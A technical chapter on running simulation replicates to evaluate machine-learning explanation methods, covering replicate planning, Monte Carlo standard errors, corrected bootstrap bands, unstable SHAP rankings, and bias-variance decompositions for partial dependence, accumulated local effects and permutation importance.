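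## Running replicates: what to redraw and how many times

The spread between replicates measures only the effect of what the experimenter redraws, so she has to decide what to redraw and how many times before the first run.

### Planning the experiment

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend planning a study under five headings: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. For example, an experimenter might use Friedman's function to test whether boosted trees flatten the drop at the end of the function's partial dependence curve for $x_1$.

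| Heading | Decision |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether gradient boosting flattens the drop, and whether an additive model flattens it more |
| Data-generating mechanisms | Friedman's function with seven independent features, 1,250 training rows, noise with a fifth of the outcome's standard deviation |
| Estimands | The drop in the true partial dependence curve between 0.74 and 1, which is 0.88 |
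| Methods | Both learners with settings fixed in advance, explained on fresh rows |
| Performance measures | Bias and variance of the computed drop, each with its own standard error |

An experimenter who also varies the sample size and the noise should preferably run every combination. Changing one factor at a time from a base case can miss an interaction, for instance if noise matters only when the sample is small.

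### The procedure

1. **Fix the design.** Write down the five decisions and set the random-number seed once, at the start. Resetting it for every replicate can go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Morris and colleagues show a plausible-looking scheme in which each simulated dataset of four numbers repeats three numbers from the one before.
2. **Draw the data.** Generate a new training sample and store the state of the random-number generator, so that a failed replicate can be rerun exactly. Give every learner the same sample.
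3. **Train.** Let the learner's own seed vary too, and check that the software does not quietly reset it. If analysts would normally tune the learner on their data, tuning belongs inside this step. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tune once per replicate, while Heiß and colleagues fixed their settings beforehand. Tuning inside the loop adds its own variation to the results.
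4. **Explain.** Compute the curve on the chosen rows, at the same grid points every time.
5. **Store the curve.** Keep its height at every grid point. With only a mean squared error per replicate, the experimenter cannot later separate bias from variance or measure the drop.
6. **Repeat** steps 2 to 5 until there are $M$ curves.
7. **Summarise.** Plot the curves first, then compute the bias and variance with their standard errors.

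The plot in step 7 can show patterns that the averages don't. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure for analysing clinical trials that was unbiased, although its estimates formed two clusters, one on each side of the true value, with almost none near it.

Some replicates will fail, for example because a model does not converge. Failures usually depend on the data, so leaving them out makes a learner look better than it is. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a preregistered simulation study, redrew no replicate for any reason, even when a training set contained no patient with the outcome.

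### What each kind of repetition captures

| What changes | What stays the same | What the spread includes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, seed and explanation sample | The process and the learner | Everything that would differ if another team repeated the study |
| Training seed | The training data and the explanation sample | Randomness inside the training program |
| Explanation sample | The fitted model | Error from averaging over a finite set of rows |
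| Bootstrap or subsample refits | The one dataset behind them | Part of the variation due to data, because the refits share rows |

Changing only the seed can make a ranking look much more reliable than it is. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained XGBoost models on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 patients and 30 measurements, then ranked the measurements by their average absolute SHAP value. When they switched off the random subsampling of rows and columns, XGBoost became deterministic, so all 50 seeds produced the same ranking. An analyst who changed only the seed would have estimated the ranking's variance as zero.

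Caraker and colleagues also compared the two sources of variation with 50 models each, counting a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. When the models used the same data and the program sampled rows at random, 67 of the 435 pairs were unstable. When the seed was fixed and each model used a different 80% of the rows, 45 were. Changing the data caused greater instability only for the least stable pair, though they describe its effect as comparable or greater. The comparison probably understates the effect of new data, because two 80% subsamples of one dataset share most of their rows, and samples of new patients would differ more.

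Repeating an analysis with new seeds is still worthwhile on a single dataset, because it reduces one source of random variation. Double machine learning, which estimates a treatment's effect while flexible models adjust for other variables, splits the rows at random into folds, and the estimate depends on the split. Its inventors recommend repeating the whole procedure and reporting the median estimate. Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, found that only 8 of 36 published applications repeated it. The median depends less on any one split, but it still depends on which people are in the sample.

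A nested design separates training from explanation. The experimenter trains $M$ models on independent samples and explains each of them on $R$ independent sets of rows:

```
training sample 1 -> model 1 -> curve 1,1   curve 1,2   ...   curve 1,R
training sample 2 -> model 2 -> curve 2,1   curve 2,2   ...   curve 2,R
      ...
training sample M -> model M -> curve M,1   curve M,2   ...   curve M,R
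```

Curves in the same line come from one fitted model, so they differ only through estimation variance. The averages of the lines differ mostly through model variance, with a small remainder of estimation variance that shrinks as $R$ grows. With 30 models and 30 curves per model, as Heiß and colleagues had, the design gives 900 curves per condition from 30 training runs. With $R = 1$, the experimenter can still measure the total variance, but she cannot tell how much of it a larger explanation sample would remove.

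Caraker and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a neural network for the breast-cancer data. They used KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values using a random set of background rows to supply the values of unrevealed features. They explained one fixed network 20 times with different sets of 50 background rows, and 47 of the 435 feature pairs (11%) were unstable. With 200 background rows, the number of unstable pairs fell to 18 (4%). When they trained 20 networks instead of reusing one, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable. Using more background rows would therefore have done little to make the ranking more reliable.

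The same reasoning helps to divide a computing budget. Suppose the model variance at a grid point is 0.04 and the estimation variance is 0.01. The average of all $M \times R$ curves then has variance

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(0.04 + \frac{0.01}{R}\right).$$

With 30 models and one explanation sample each ($R = 1$), the standard error of the average is 0.041. Raising $R$ to 30 lowers it only to 0.037, while doubling the number of models and keeping $R = 1$ lowers it to 0.029. Extra explanation samples help measure estimation variance, but they add little precision to the estimated bias unless averaging contributes a large part of the error.

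### How many replicates

The estimated bias is itself an average over a finite number of replicates, so it would come out differently in another run of the whole simulation. Its Monte Carlo standard error measures how much:

$$\text{SE}(\widehat{\text{bias}}) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}}{M}},$$

where Var is the variance of the estimates between replicates. In the example with Friedman's function, suppose the computed drop has a standard deviation of 0.4 between replicates. The table also includes the standard errors of two other common results, using formulas from Morris and colleagues. Coverage is the share of replicates in which a confidence interval contains its target.

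| Monte Carlo standard error of | $M = 30$ | $M = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the drop | 0.073 | 0.013 |
| Standard deviation between replicates, as a share of its value | 13% | 2.2% |
| Coverage, if it is really 95% | 4.0 points | 0.7 points |

If boosting flattens the drop by 0.1 on average, 30 replicates are too few to reliably distinguish this bias from zero. With 1,000 replicates, the bias is about eight standard errors from zero. The earlier example of two learners used five replicates each, which is far too few to measure bias. The second learner's slopes averaged exactly the true 2.0, but that average has a standard error of 0.25, so the learner could easily have a bias of 0.3 in either direction.

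Using too few replicates also inflates the estimate of squared bias. On average, the estimate exceeds the true value by Var/$M$. In the same example, an unbiased learner would have an estimated squared bias of about 0.005 after 30 replicates and 0.0002 after 1,000. A small positive squared bias in a published table may therefore be only Monte Carlo error.

To choose $M$, the experimenter decides what standard error she can accept and rearranges the formula:

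$$M = \frac{\text{Var}}{\text{SE}^2}.$$

A standard error of 0.025 for the drop requires $(0.4/0.025)^2 = 256$ replicates. In a worked example comparing three survival models, Morris and colleagues expected a standard deviation of at most 0.2 and wanted a standard error of 0.005, which required 1,600 repetitions. One model, fitted where its assumptions were false, had a bias of 0.049 on a true effect of −0.5. With 30 repetitions, that bias would have been only about two standard errors from zero. Estimating coverage tends to take more repetitions. A standard error of half a percentage point requires 1,900 if the true coverage is 95%, and 10,000 if it is 50%.

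Few researchers make this calculation. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found that 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that gave a single number of repetitions, only four gave any reason for it.

Training can be too slow to run many replicates. At an hour per model, 30 replicates take a little over a day on one machine and 1,000 take about six weeks. A pilot of perhaps 20 replicates gives a rough estimate of the variance, from which the experimenter can work out how small a bias she could detect in the time she has. If she could detect only large biases, she may do better to drop some conditions and run more replicates of the rest.

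Giving every learner the same simulated datasets also saves a lot of computing when the aim is to compare learners. Suppose two learners each have a standard deviation of 0.4, and their errors correlate at 0.9 because both err in similar ways on an unusual sample. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.57 if each learner had its own independent datasets, so a tenth of the replicates gives the same precision. Sharing datasets does not make the estimate of either learner's own bias more precise.

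The number of replicates can also differ between learners. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* compares established methods with tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that read a labelled table and predict new rows without further training. The researchers used variances from a pilot to set 500 replicates for the established methods, 200 for the foundation models on training sets of up to 1,000 patients, and 150 on sets of 3,000. If two methods have the same variance, the one with 150 replicates has a standard error 1.8 times as large as the one with 500. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran 50 replicates per scenario and acknowledge that 50 is too few to resolve every small difference.

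The plan for the clinical simulation also ruled out changing these numbers after seeing a result. Morris and colleagues are less strict and count the ease of adding replicates as an advantage of simulation. Both positions are reasonable, as long as the experimenter adds replicates because a standard error is too large. Adding them until one learner appears better would bias the comparison.

### Refitting one real dataset

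An analyst with one real dataset cannot draw fresh samples, so she resamples the rows she has. A bootstrap draws $n$ rows with replacement, so each training set contains about 63.2% of the distinct rows. Subsampling draws 63.2% of the rows without replacement. She trains a model on each resample, averages the partial dependence curves and uses their spread to draw a confidence band.

Molnar and colleagues also tested such bands in the coverage experiment described earlier, using data from a linear and a nonlinear process. They ran it 10,000 times with linear models, single trees and random forests, computing each band from 15 refits. With fresh data for every refit, the nominal 95% bands for partial dependence covered the learner's average curve about 95% of the time. When the refits reused one dataset, the bands covered it only 33% to 59% of the time.

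| Learner | Partial dependence, uncorrected | Partial dependence, corrected | Permutation importance, uncorrected | Permutation importance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 33–43% | 80–90% | 21–31% | 59–81% |
| Random forest | 35–39% | 83–87% | 38–47% | 86–94% |
| Single tree | 47–59% | 91–98% | 34–68% | 81–99% |

The uncorrected bands are too narrow because the refits are not independent. If the 918 heart-disease patients happen to include several unusually ill 35-year-olds, most resamples will contain most of them, and nearly every refitted curve will have a bump at 35. This agreement makes the curve look more precisely estimated than it is.

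Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one refit's estimate over all possible datasets, and let $r$ be the correlation between two refits of the same dataset. The average of $m$ refits has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

The sample variance between the refits, $S^2$, cannot detect what they have in common, and on average it equals only $\sigma^2(1-r)$. The usual formula for the variance of a mean, $S^2/m$, therefore leaves out the shared part completely. The right multiple of $S^2$ is

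$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

This also explains why more refits make coverage worse. The $1/m$ term shrinks and the band narrows, but the average converges on the curve this particular dataset produces, including the bump. Even infinitely many refits would leave a variance of $r\sigma^2$.

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction for a similar problem, estimating a model's prediction error from overlapping splits. It replaces the unknown $r/(1-r)$ with $n_2/n_1$, the number of held-out rows divided by the number of training rows, which is 0.58 when 63.2% of rows are used for training. With 15 refits, the correction raises the multiplier from 0.067 to 0.65 and makes the bands about three times as wide. Coverage for partial dependence rises to between 80% and 98%.

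Molnar and colleagues call the correction rough because it assumes that the correlation depends only on how many rows the refits share. Under the formula for $r$, using $n_2/n_1$ amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.368, which is the correlation between the means of two random held-out sets that each contain 36.8% of the rows. The correction is therefore about right when most of the variation comes from averaging over held-out rows. Two training sets that each contain 63.2% of the rows are more alike, so an estimate that behaves like an average of its training rows has a correlation of 0.632 between refits, and the correct ratio is then 1.72. With that correlation, 15 refits should give about 32% coverage without the correction and 78% with it. Molnar and colleagues measured 33% and 80% for linear models on subsamples of 1,000 observations from the linear process.

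In another of their simulations, a favourable case, the outcome is a linear function of five features with little noise. A linear model therefore learns the slopes well, and most of the error in its partial dependence comes from averaging over held-out rows. Corrected bands from 15 subsamples covered the true curve 95% of the time. Bands based only on the linear model's standard errors covered it 34% to 35% of the time, because they left out the error from averaging.

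Molnar and colleagues tried between 2 and 30 refits and recommend about 15. With fewer than 10, the bands are wide and the average curve is unstable. Beyond 20, the bands hardly narrow, while coverage keeps falling. A more careful method based on repeated nested cross-validation can take up to 1,000 times as much computing.

Even a perfect correction would fix only the variance. Refitting real data, as the heart-disease analyst did with 15 forests, cannot reveal a bias that all the fits share. Morris and colleagues use the term "bias-eliminated coverage" for coverage measured against the method's own average, as in the table above. They recommend it for finding out why intervals fail, but warn against using it as a performance measure in its own right.

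If a learner's bias stays the same as the dataset grows, its 95% band covers the true curve less often. Suppose the bias at some point of the curve equals one standard error. A correctly computed 95% band then contains the truth 83% of the time. With four times as much data, the standard error halves and coverage falls to 48%. Another fourfold increase lowers coverage to 2%, although the band still covers the learner's own average 95% of the time.

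### Rankings of correlated features

Feature rankings have a further problem, because a small change in two importance scores can reverse their order. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can have all three of the following properties when different models rank two features in opposite orders:

- It is faithful: whenever a model assigns one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
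- It is stable: the same ranking applies to every model the learner might produce.
- It is complete: it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof uses two models, one that gives feature $j$ more importance than $k$ and one that does the opposite. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for the model that relies more on $k$, so it is not faithful to that model. The researchers verified the proof by computer.

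How much it matters depends on whether, and how often, the learner produces such opposite models. The theorem assumes that they exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must exist for correlated features if the data-generating process and the learner both treat the two features symmetrically. In that case each order comes up half the time, which is why they claim that ranking correlated features amounts to tossing a coin.

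Real features are rarely interchangeable in this way. In the breast-cancer data, two measurements of tumour size, worst perimeter and worst area, correlate at 0.98 and swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Mean area and mean concave points correlate at 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one clearly matters more than the other. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history correlate at 0.86, but no correlated pair was unstable. The proof does not use correlation. Two independent features with equal effects will also swap places from one sample to the next, although correlation makes it easier for a learner to rely on either one.

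The main breast-cancer experiment also mixed two sources of variation, randomness in the model and changes in the test set. Caraker and colleagues gave each of 50 models its own random split into training and test rows and computed the SHAP values on the test rows. Of the 435 pairs, 162 (37%) were unstable. When they fixed the split and changed only the training seed, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. They conclude that randomness in the model accounts for about 63% of the instability and the changing test set for the rest.

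The 23% fairly measures the effect of retraining with a new seed on this dataset with these settings. The extra 60 pairs are harder to interpret because a new split changes the training rows as well as the test rows, so some of these pairs may be unstable because the models learned from different patients. To isolate the effect of the test set, one would keep each fitted model and explain it on several test sets, as in the nested design. The count of unstable pairs also depends on details of the set-up. The seed-only comparison described earlier used the same dataset but found 67 unstable pairs rather than 102.

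They propose averaging the importance scores over many models and reporting a tie when the difference is small compared with its standard error. For the two measurements of tumour size, the order still differed between averages of 25 models 30% of the time, but never between averages of 50. However, they had trained only 50 models, so unless they drew models with replacement, every average of 50 used the same models and the order could not change. Groups of 25 taken from the same 50 models also overlap heavily, so 30% may be too low.

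The theorem does not change the target in a simulation, because the true function has only one set of importances. If two features are equally important in it, the correct answer is a tie, and a score that rewards a strict order adds noise to the benchmark. If they differ, one order is correct, and the experimenter can count how often the learner finds it across replicates with fresh data. A learner that puts the wrong feature first in 48% of replicates has a variance problem, which averaging over fresh samples can solve. A learner that does so in 95% is biased, and averaging would only make the wrong order look more certain.

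## Splitting explanation error into bias and variance

Averaging over many training runs reduces the variance between fitted models, and averaging over more rows reduces the variance in the computation, but neither reduces bias. To know which kind of averaging will help, if either, an experimenter needs a formula that splits the total error into these three parts.

Molnar and colleagues derived one for the exact partial dependence curve of a fitted model, the curve one would get from unlimited rows:

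$$E_F\big[(PD_{\hat f} - PD_f)^2\big] = \big(E_F[PD_{\hat f}] - PD_f\big)^2 + \text{Var}_F[PD_{\hat f}].$$

The subscript $F$ means an average over the fitted models the learner might produce. They pointed out that computing the curve from a finite number of rows adds error, but left that error out of the formula. Heiß and colleagues extended the formula to the curve an analyst actually plots, and derived the same split for accumulated local effects.

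### Deriving the formula

Take one point on the curve, such as age 55. Let $\theta$ be the true height there and $T$ the computed height, which depends on the fitted model and on the explanation sample. Expanding the square gives

$$E[(T-\theta)^2] = \theta^2 - 2\theta E[T] + E[T^2].$$

For any random quantity, the mean of the square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Apply this rule while holding the model fixed, so that only the explanation sample varies. If $m(\hat f)$ is the model's average computed height over explanation samples, then

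$$E[T^2 \mid \hat f] = \text{Var}(T \mid \hat f) + m(\hat f)^2.$$

Now average over fitted models and apply the rule again, this time to $m(\hat f)$, whose mean is $E[T]$:

$$E[T^2] = E_F[\text{Var}(T \mid \hat f)] + \text{Var}_F[m(\hat f)] + E[T]^2.$$

Substituting this into the first line and collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives the result:

$$E[(T-\theta)^2] = \underbrace{(E[T]-\theta)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_F[m(\hat f)]}_{\text{model variance}} + \underbrace{E_F[\text{Var}(T \mid \hat f)]}_{\text{estimation variance}}.$$

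For example, suppose the truth is 2.0 and the learner produces only two models, equally often. Depending on the rows, the computed height is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1.7 for one model, and 1.9 or 2.1 for the other. The models average 1.6 and 2.0, and the overall mean is 1.8. The squared bias is 0.04, the model variance is 0.04 and the estimation variance is 0.01. These add up to 0.09, which equals the average of the four squared errors (0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01).

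To split the bias, add and subtract the fitted model's exact curve:

$$E[T]-\theta = \underbrace{E_F[m(\hat f) - PD_{\hat f}]}_{\text{estimation bias}} + \underbrace{E_F[PD_{\hat f}] - PD_f}_{\text{model bias}}.$$

The mean squared error formula squares the sum of these two terms, so an estimation bias of +0.2 and a model bias of −0.2 cancel out.

### The components for partial dependence

**Model bias.** Partial dependence is an average of predictions, and one can take averages in either order. Averaging over models first gives

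$$E_F[PD_{\hat f}(x_S)] - PD_f(x_S) = E_{X_C}\big[E_F[\hat f(x_S, X_C)] - f(x_S, X_C)\big].$$

The curve's bias at $x_S$ is therefore the learner's bias, averaged over the other features. A learner that predicts too high for half the rows and too low for the other half can have an unbiased curve.

A learner that fits only sums of one-feature curves cannot represent the product $x_1x_2$ in the function used earlier, $f = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$. If the features are independent standard normals, the best such model leaves the product out. Its predictions are then wrong by $x_1x_2$, but this error averages to zero over $x_2$, so the partial dependence of $x_1$ is exactly right.

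If the features have a correlation of 0.9, the best additive model approximates the product with squared terms, because $x_1x_2$ is usually close to $x_1^2$. For a correlation $\rho$, least squares gives each squared term an extra coefficient of $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, which is 0.497 here. The centred partial dependence of $x_1$ then has a bias of $0.497(x_1^2-1)$, or 1.49 at $x_1 = 2$. The additive model predicts fairly well where there are data, but partial dependence also averages over rows that combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, where the approximation is poor.

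**Model variance.** Let $U$ be the difference between one model's prediction for a row and the learner's average prediction for that row. The model's partial dependence differs from the learner's average curve by the mean of $U$ over rows. The square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares, so

$$\text{Var}_F[PD_{\hat f}(x_S)] \le E_{X_C}\big[\text{Var}_F[\hat f(x_S, X_C)]\big].$$

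The curve's variance between training runs is at most the average variance of the individual predictions. Suppose each prediction has a variance of 0.04 between runs. If a new run moves all the predictions up or down by the same amount, the curve's variance is also 0.04. If the deviations for different rows have a correlation of 0.25, the curve's variance falls to about 0.01. When features are correlated, the average variance includes predictions for improbable combinations of features, where fitted models tend to differ most, so the bound can be large.

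**Estimation variance.** With the model fixed, the computed height is a mean of $n$ independent predictions, and its variance is the variance of one prediction divided by $n$:

$$E_F[\text{Var}(T \mid \hat f)] = \frac{1}{n}E_F\big[\text{Var}(\hat f(x_S, X_C) \mid \hat f)\big].$$

The variance on the right measures how far apart the individual ICE curves are at $x_S$. In the example, if a model has learned $f$ exactly, its ICE curves have variance $0.5 + x_1^2$. This is 4.5 at $x_1 = 2$, so the estimation variance with 1,000 rows is 0.0045.

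Centring each curve removes the vertical gaps between curves of the same shape, and the remaining variance is $x_1^2$, which gives 0.004 at $x_1=2$ and zero at $x_1=0$. This variance comes only from interactions. If the fitted model contains no interaction with the feature, its centred ICE curves coincide, and one row is enough to compute the centred partial dependence. The relevant interactions are those in the fitted model, and Heiß and colleagues note that boosted trees can learn interactions that the true function does not have.

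An analyst can estimate this component from one model and one set of rows. Molnar and colleagues divide the sample variance of the ICE curves at each point by the number of rows. If the heart-disease analyst sets the age of her 367 held-out patients to 55 and their predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the ordinary partial dependence curve at that age is $0.3/\sqrt{367} = 0.016$. A confidence band based on this standard error applies only to her one forest and doesn't include the variation between forests.

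Some models supply the opposite kind of band, which leaves out the error from averaging over rows, as the earlier band from a linear model's standard errors did. In the same simulation, Molnar and colleagues tested a Gaussian process, which outputs an uncertainty with every prediction. Its nominal 95% bands covered the true curve 66% of the time with 200 observations and 71% with 1,000.

The **estimation bias** is zero for any number of explanation rows if those rows were not used in training. They are then a random sample independent of the fitted model, so each prediction has an expected value of $PD_{\hat f}(x_S)$, and so does the mean of the predictions.

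This argument fails for training rows. In an extreme case, the true function is 3 everywhere and the learner stores every training outcome. It returns a stored outcome when the other features exactly match those of a training row, and predicts 0 otherwise. New rows almost never match, so the model's exact partial dependence is 0 and the model bias is −3. On the training rows, every prediction is a stored outcome, so the computed curve averages 3 and the estimation bias is +3. The two biases cancel, so the plot is correct on average even though the model predicts 0 for almost every new row.

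Heiß and colleagues measured this bias for realistic learners by simulation rather than deriving it, and found it negligible for partial dependence.

### The components for accumulated local effects

The earlier definition of accumulated local effects used slopes, but a tree model's predictions are flat between sudden jumps and have no useful slope. Heiß and colleagues therefore work with differences across intervals. For interval $k$, which runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, let

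$$\Delta_k(x_C) = \hat f(z_k, x_C) - \hat f(z_{k-1}, x_C).$$

The uncentred curve at $x_S$ is the sum of the average differences in all intervals up to $x_S$, where each average uses only the $n_k$ rows inside its interval. The derivation of the three-part formula carries over unchanged, because it did not depend on how $T$ was computed. The bias now has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}E[T] - ALE_f ={}& \underbrace{E_F[m(\hat f) - ALE^K_{\hat f}]}_{\text{finite rows}} + \underbrace{E_F[ALE^K_{\hat f} - ALE_{\hat f}]}_{\text{discretisation}} \\ &+ \underbrace{E_F[ALE_{\hat f}] - ALE_f}_{\text{model bias}}.\end{aligned}$$

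Here $ALE^K_{\hat f}$ is the model's curve with $K$ fixed intervals and unlimited rows, and $ALE_{\hat f}$ is its limit as the intervals become infinitely narrow. The estimation bias consists of finite-row bias and discretisation bias.

On held-out rows, the finite-row bias is zero as long as every interval contains at least one row. Given which rows fall into an interval, their average difference is an unbiased estimate of the interval's true average difference, so the curve, which sums these estimates, is also unbiased. An empty interval has no average, so the program has to substitute a value. If it uses zero, the curve leaves out the change across that interval.

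This can easily happen with small samples. If 250 rows fall at random into 100 equally likely intervals, each interval is empty with probability $0.99^{250} = 0.081$, so about eight are empty in a typical sample. For a feature with a steady upward effect, substituting zeros would flatten the curve by about 8% on average. With 1,250 rows, a sample very rarely has any empty intervals.

Apley recommends placing the boundaries at quantiles of the explanation sample, which also avoids empty intervals unless many values are tied. But the boundaries then differ between replicates. Heiß and colleagues instead used quantiles of the known distribution, so all replicates shared the same grid.

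**Discretisation bias** is the error from wide intervals, which in the earlier example turned a true rise of 5.6 into 4.72. It arises only when the feature interacts with another, because the rows in a wide interval may then have a different average effect from the rows in each small step within it. If the feature's effect is the same for every row, so is the difference across an interval, and the curve is exact at the interval boundaries however wide the intervals are.

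The **model bias** is the sum of the learner's biases in the differences, each averaged over rows near its interval. It is zero if the learner is unbiased everywhere. Errors that don't change the differences don't add to it, so a learner that predicts 3 too high for every row also has zero model bias.

Because each difference uses only nearby rows, this bias can be much smaller than for partial dependence. With features correlated at 0.9, the additive learner has an accumulated local effects curve of $x_1 + 0.497x_1^2$ before centring, while the true curve is $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2$. After centring, the error at $x_1 = 2$ is 0.14, compared with 1.49 for partial dependence from the same model.

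**Model variance.** At the end of interval $k$, the model variance is at most

$$k\sum_{j=1}^{k} E\big[\text{Var}_F[\Delta_j(X_C)] \,\big|\, X_S \in I_j\big],$$

where $I_j$ is interval $j$. The factor $k$ covers the worst case, in which all the intervals err in the same direction. Suppose there are 50 intervals and each difference has a variance of 0.0001 between training runs. The bound is 0.25, but if the deviations in different intervals are independent, the actual variance is at most 0.005. The bound shows that only the variability of local differences matters, but it is too loose to predict how much a curve will vary.

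**Estimation variance.** With at least one row in every interval, the estimation variance is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} E\left[\frac{\sigma_j^2(\hat f)}{n_j}\right],$$

where $\sigma_j^2(\hat f)$ is the variance of the differences among rows in interval $j$. Heiß and colleagues also include a term for the random allocation of rows to intervals. Their own proof of unbiasedness implies that this term is zero when the intervals are fixed and none is empty, because the expected curve is then the same for every allocation.

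Again, only interactions contribute, but each average now uses only the rows in one interval, about $n/K$ instead of $n$. Suppose a tree model jumps at a threshold by 2 for half the rows and by 0 for the rest, so the jump has a variance of 1 across rows. With 1,000 rows, partial dependence estimates the average jump with a variance of 0.001. Accumulated local effects with 100 intervals use only the roughly 10 rows in the interval that contains the threshold, so the variance is about 0.1.

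For a smooth model, doubling the number of intervals halves the rows in each, but it also halves the typical difference across an interval, which divides the variance of that difference by four. The total variance, summed over twice as many intervals, stays about the same. Narrow intervals are therefore much riskier for boosted trees than for smooth models.

### Estimating the components from replicates

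An experimenter estimates each expectation by averaging over replicates. Suppose the true value at one grid point is 2.0, and five refits on fresh data give 1.6, 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.5. Their mean is $\bar T = 1.7$.

| Component | Estimator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $\bar T - \theta$ | −0.3 |
| Total variance | $\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m (T_m - \bar T)^2$ | 0.10/4 = 0.025 |
| Mean squared error | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (T_m - \theta)^2$ | 0.55/5 = 0.11 |

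(Heiß and colleagues subtract the mean from the truth in their table of estimators, which would give a bias of +0.3. The square is the same.)

The squared bias of 0.09 and the variance of 0.025 add up to 0.115, not 0.11. Dividing the sum of squares by five instead of four gives a variance of 0.02 and restores the equality, but this variance is too small on average. It is more useful to correct the squared bias, which the scatter of the mean inflates by $\text{Var}/M$ on average, as described earlier. Subtracting the estimated inflation gives $0.09 - 0.025/5 = 0.085$, which adds up to exactly 0.11 with the sample variance of 0.025. This works for any set of replicates, because dividing by four instead of five adds $\text{Var}/M$ to the variance, $0.005$ here, and the correction subtracts the same amount from the squared bias. The corrected squared bias can be slightly negative when the true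 bias is close to zero.

The inflation can account for all of a reported bias. For one feature with no effect, Heiß and colleagues report a bias of 0.0190 and a variance of 0.0114 from 30 replicates of an overfitted additive model. An unbiased learner with that variance would typically show an estimated bias of $\sqrt{0.0114/30} = 0.0195$, so the reported value is not evidence of bias.

The variance of 0.025 still combines model variance with estimation variance. The nested design described earlier separates them. With two new sets of rows per model, the results might be:

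| Model | First set | Second set | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.005 |

The estimation variance is the average of the last column, 0.007. Subtracting it from the total variance leaves a model variance of 0.018. One can also compute the model variance from the new results alone. The variance of the five row averages, minus the estimation variance that remains in them ($0.007/2$), is 0.013. The two answers differ because five models are too few to measure a variance well.

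The subtraction can give a negative model variance. Heiß and colleagues got negative values for some accumulated local effects curves and left those entries blank. They suspect the cause was an unstable allocation of rows to intervals.

Explanations computed on training rows pose a further difficulty, because nobody can redraw a model's training rows and still have the same model. Heiß and colleagues used fresh rows for this step, so their estimation variance for training-row explanations is that of an independent sample. In the example of the learner that stores outcomes, the model determines the rows completely, so by the strict definition all the variance would be model variance.

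These estimators also do not split the bias into model bias and estimation bias. Partial dependence computed on held-out rows has no estimation bias, so its bias is all model bias. In other cases, the experimenter can separate the two by explaining each fitted model on a very large fresh sample, using very narrow intervals for accumulated local effects. If these nearly exact curves averaged 1.75 in the example above, the model bias would be −0.25 and the estimation bias −0.05.

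### Why permutation importance behaves differently

Molnar and colleagues call a learner unbiased if its fitted models average out to the true function, $E_F[\hat f(x)] = f(x)$. Their first theorem is that if the learner is unbiased, the partial dependence of its models is also unbiased. The proof uses the same exchange of averages as above. It requires that predictions stay finite and that the learner is unbiased at every input in the average, including rare combinations of features.

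Unbiasedness is sufficient but not necessary, as the additive learner with independent features showed. It is also a strong assumption. Many learners are designed to have some bias in return for lower variance, such as the lasso, which shrinks its coefficients. A small training sample can also keep a flexible learner from reaching the true function.

Permutation importance depends on squared errors, which do not average out in the same way. Let $X$ be a row, $Y$ its outcome with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tilde X$ the same row after the feature has a new value. For an unbiased learner tested on new rows, the expected squared errors before and after the replacement are

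$$\begin{aligned}\text{before:}\quad & \sigma^2 + E[\text{Var}_F[\hat f(X)]],\\ \text{after:}\quad & \sigma^2 + E[(f(X) - f(\tilde X))^2] + E[\text{Var}_F[\hat f(\tilde X)]].\end{aligned}$$

The importance is the difference between them. The noise cancels, and $E[(f(X)-f(\tilde X))^2]$ is the true importance, so the bias is

$$E[\text{Var}_F[\hat f(\tilde X)]] - E[\text{Var}_F[\hat f(X)]].$$

In a 2021 version of their paper, Molnar and colleagues call this term variance inflation. It is zero when the altered rows have the same distribution as the real ones, which holds if the feature is independent of the others. If the features are dependent, permutation creates unusual rows, and predictions for those rows usually vary more between fitted models.

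Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and $x_2$ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Ordinary linear regression is unbiased here, so the estimated slope of $x_2$ averages zero and its partial dependence is flat on average. With 100 training rows, however, predictions have a variance of about 0.02 on real rows and 0.11 on rows where $x_2$ has been permuted. Because of this difference, the permutation importance of $x_2$ averages about 0.09, although its true importance is zero.

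The bias arises because permuting $x_2$ stops the errors in the two slopes from cancelling. When the estimated slope of $x_1$ is too low, the slope of $x_2$ tends to be too high, and on real rows the two errors nearly cancel because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal. The bias is inversely proportional to the training sample size and is about 0.001 with 10,000 rows.

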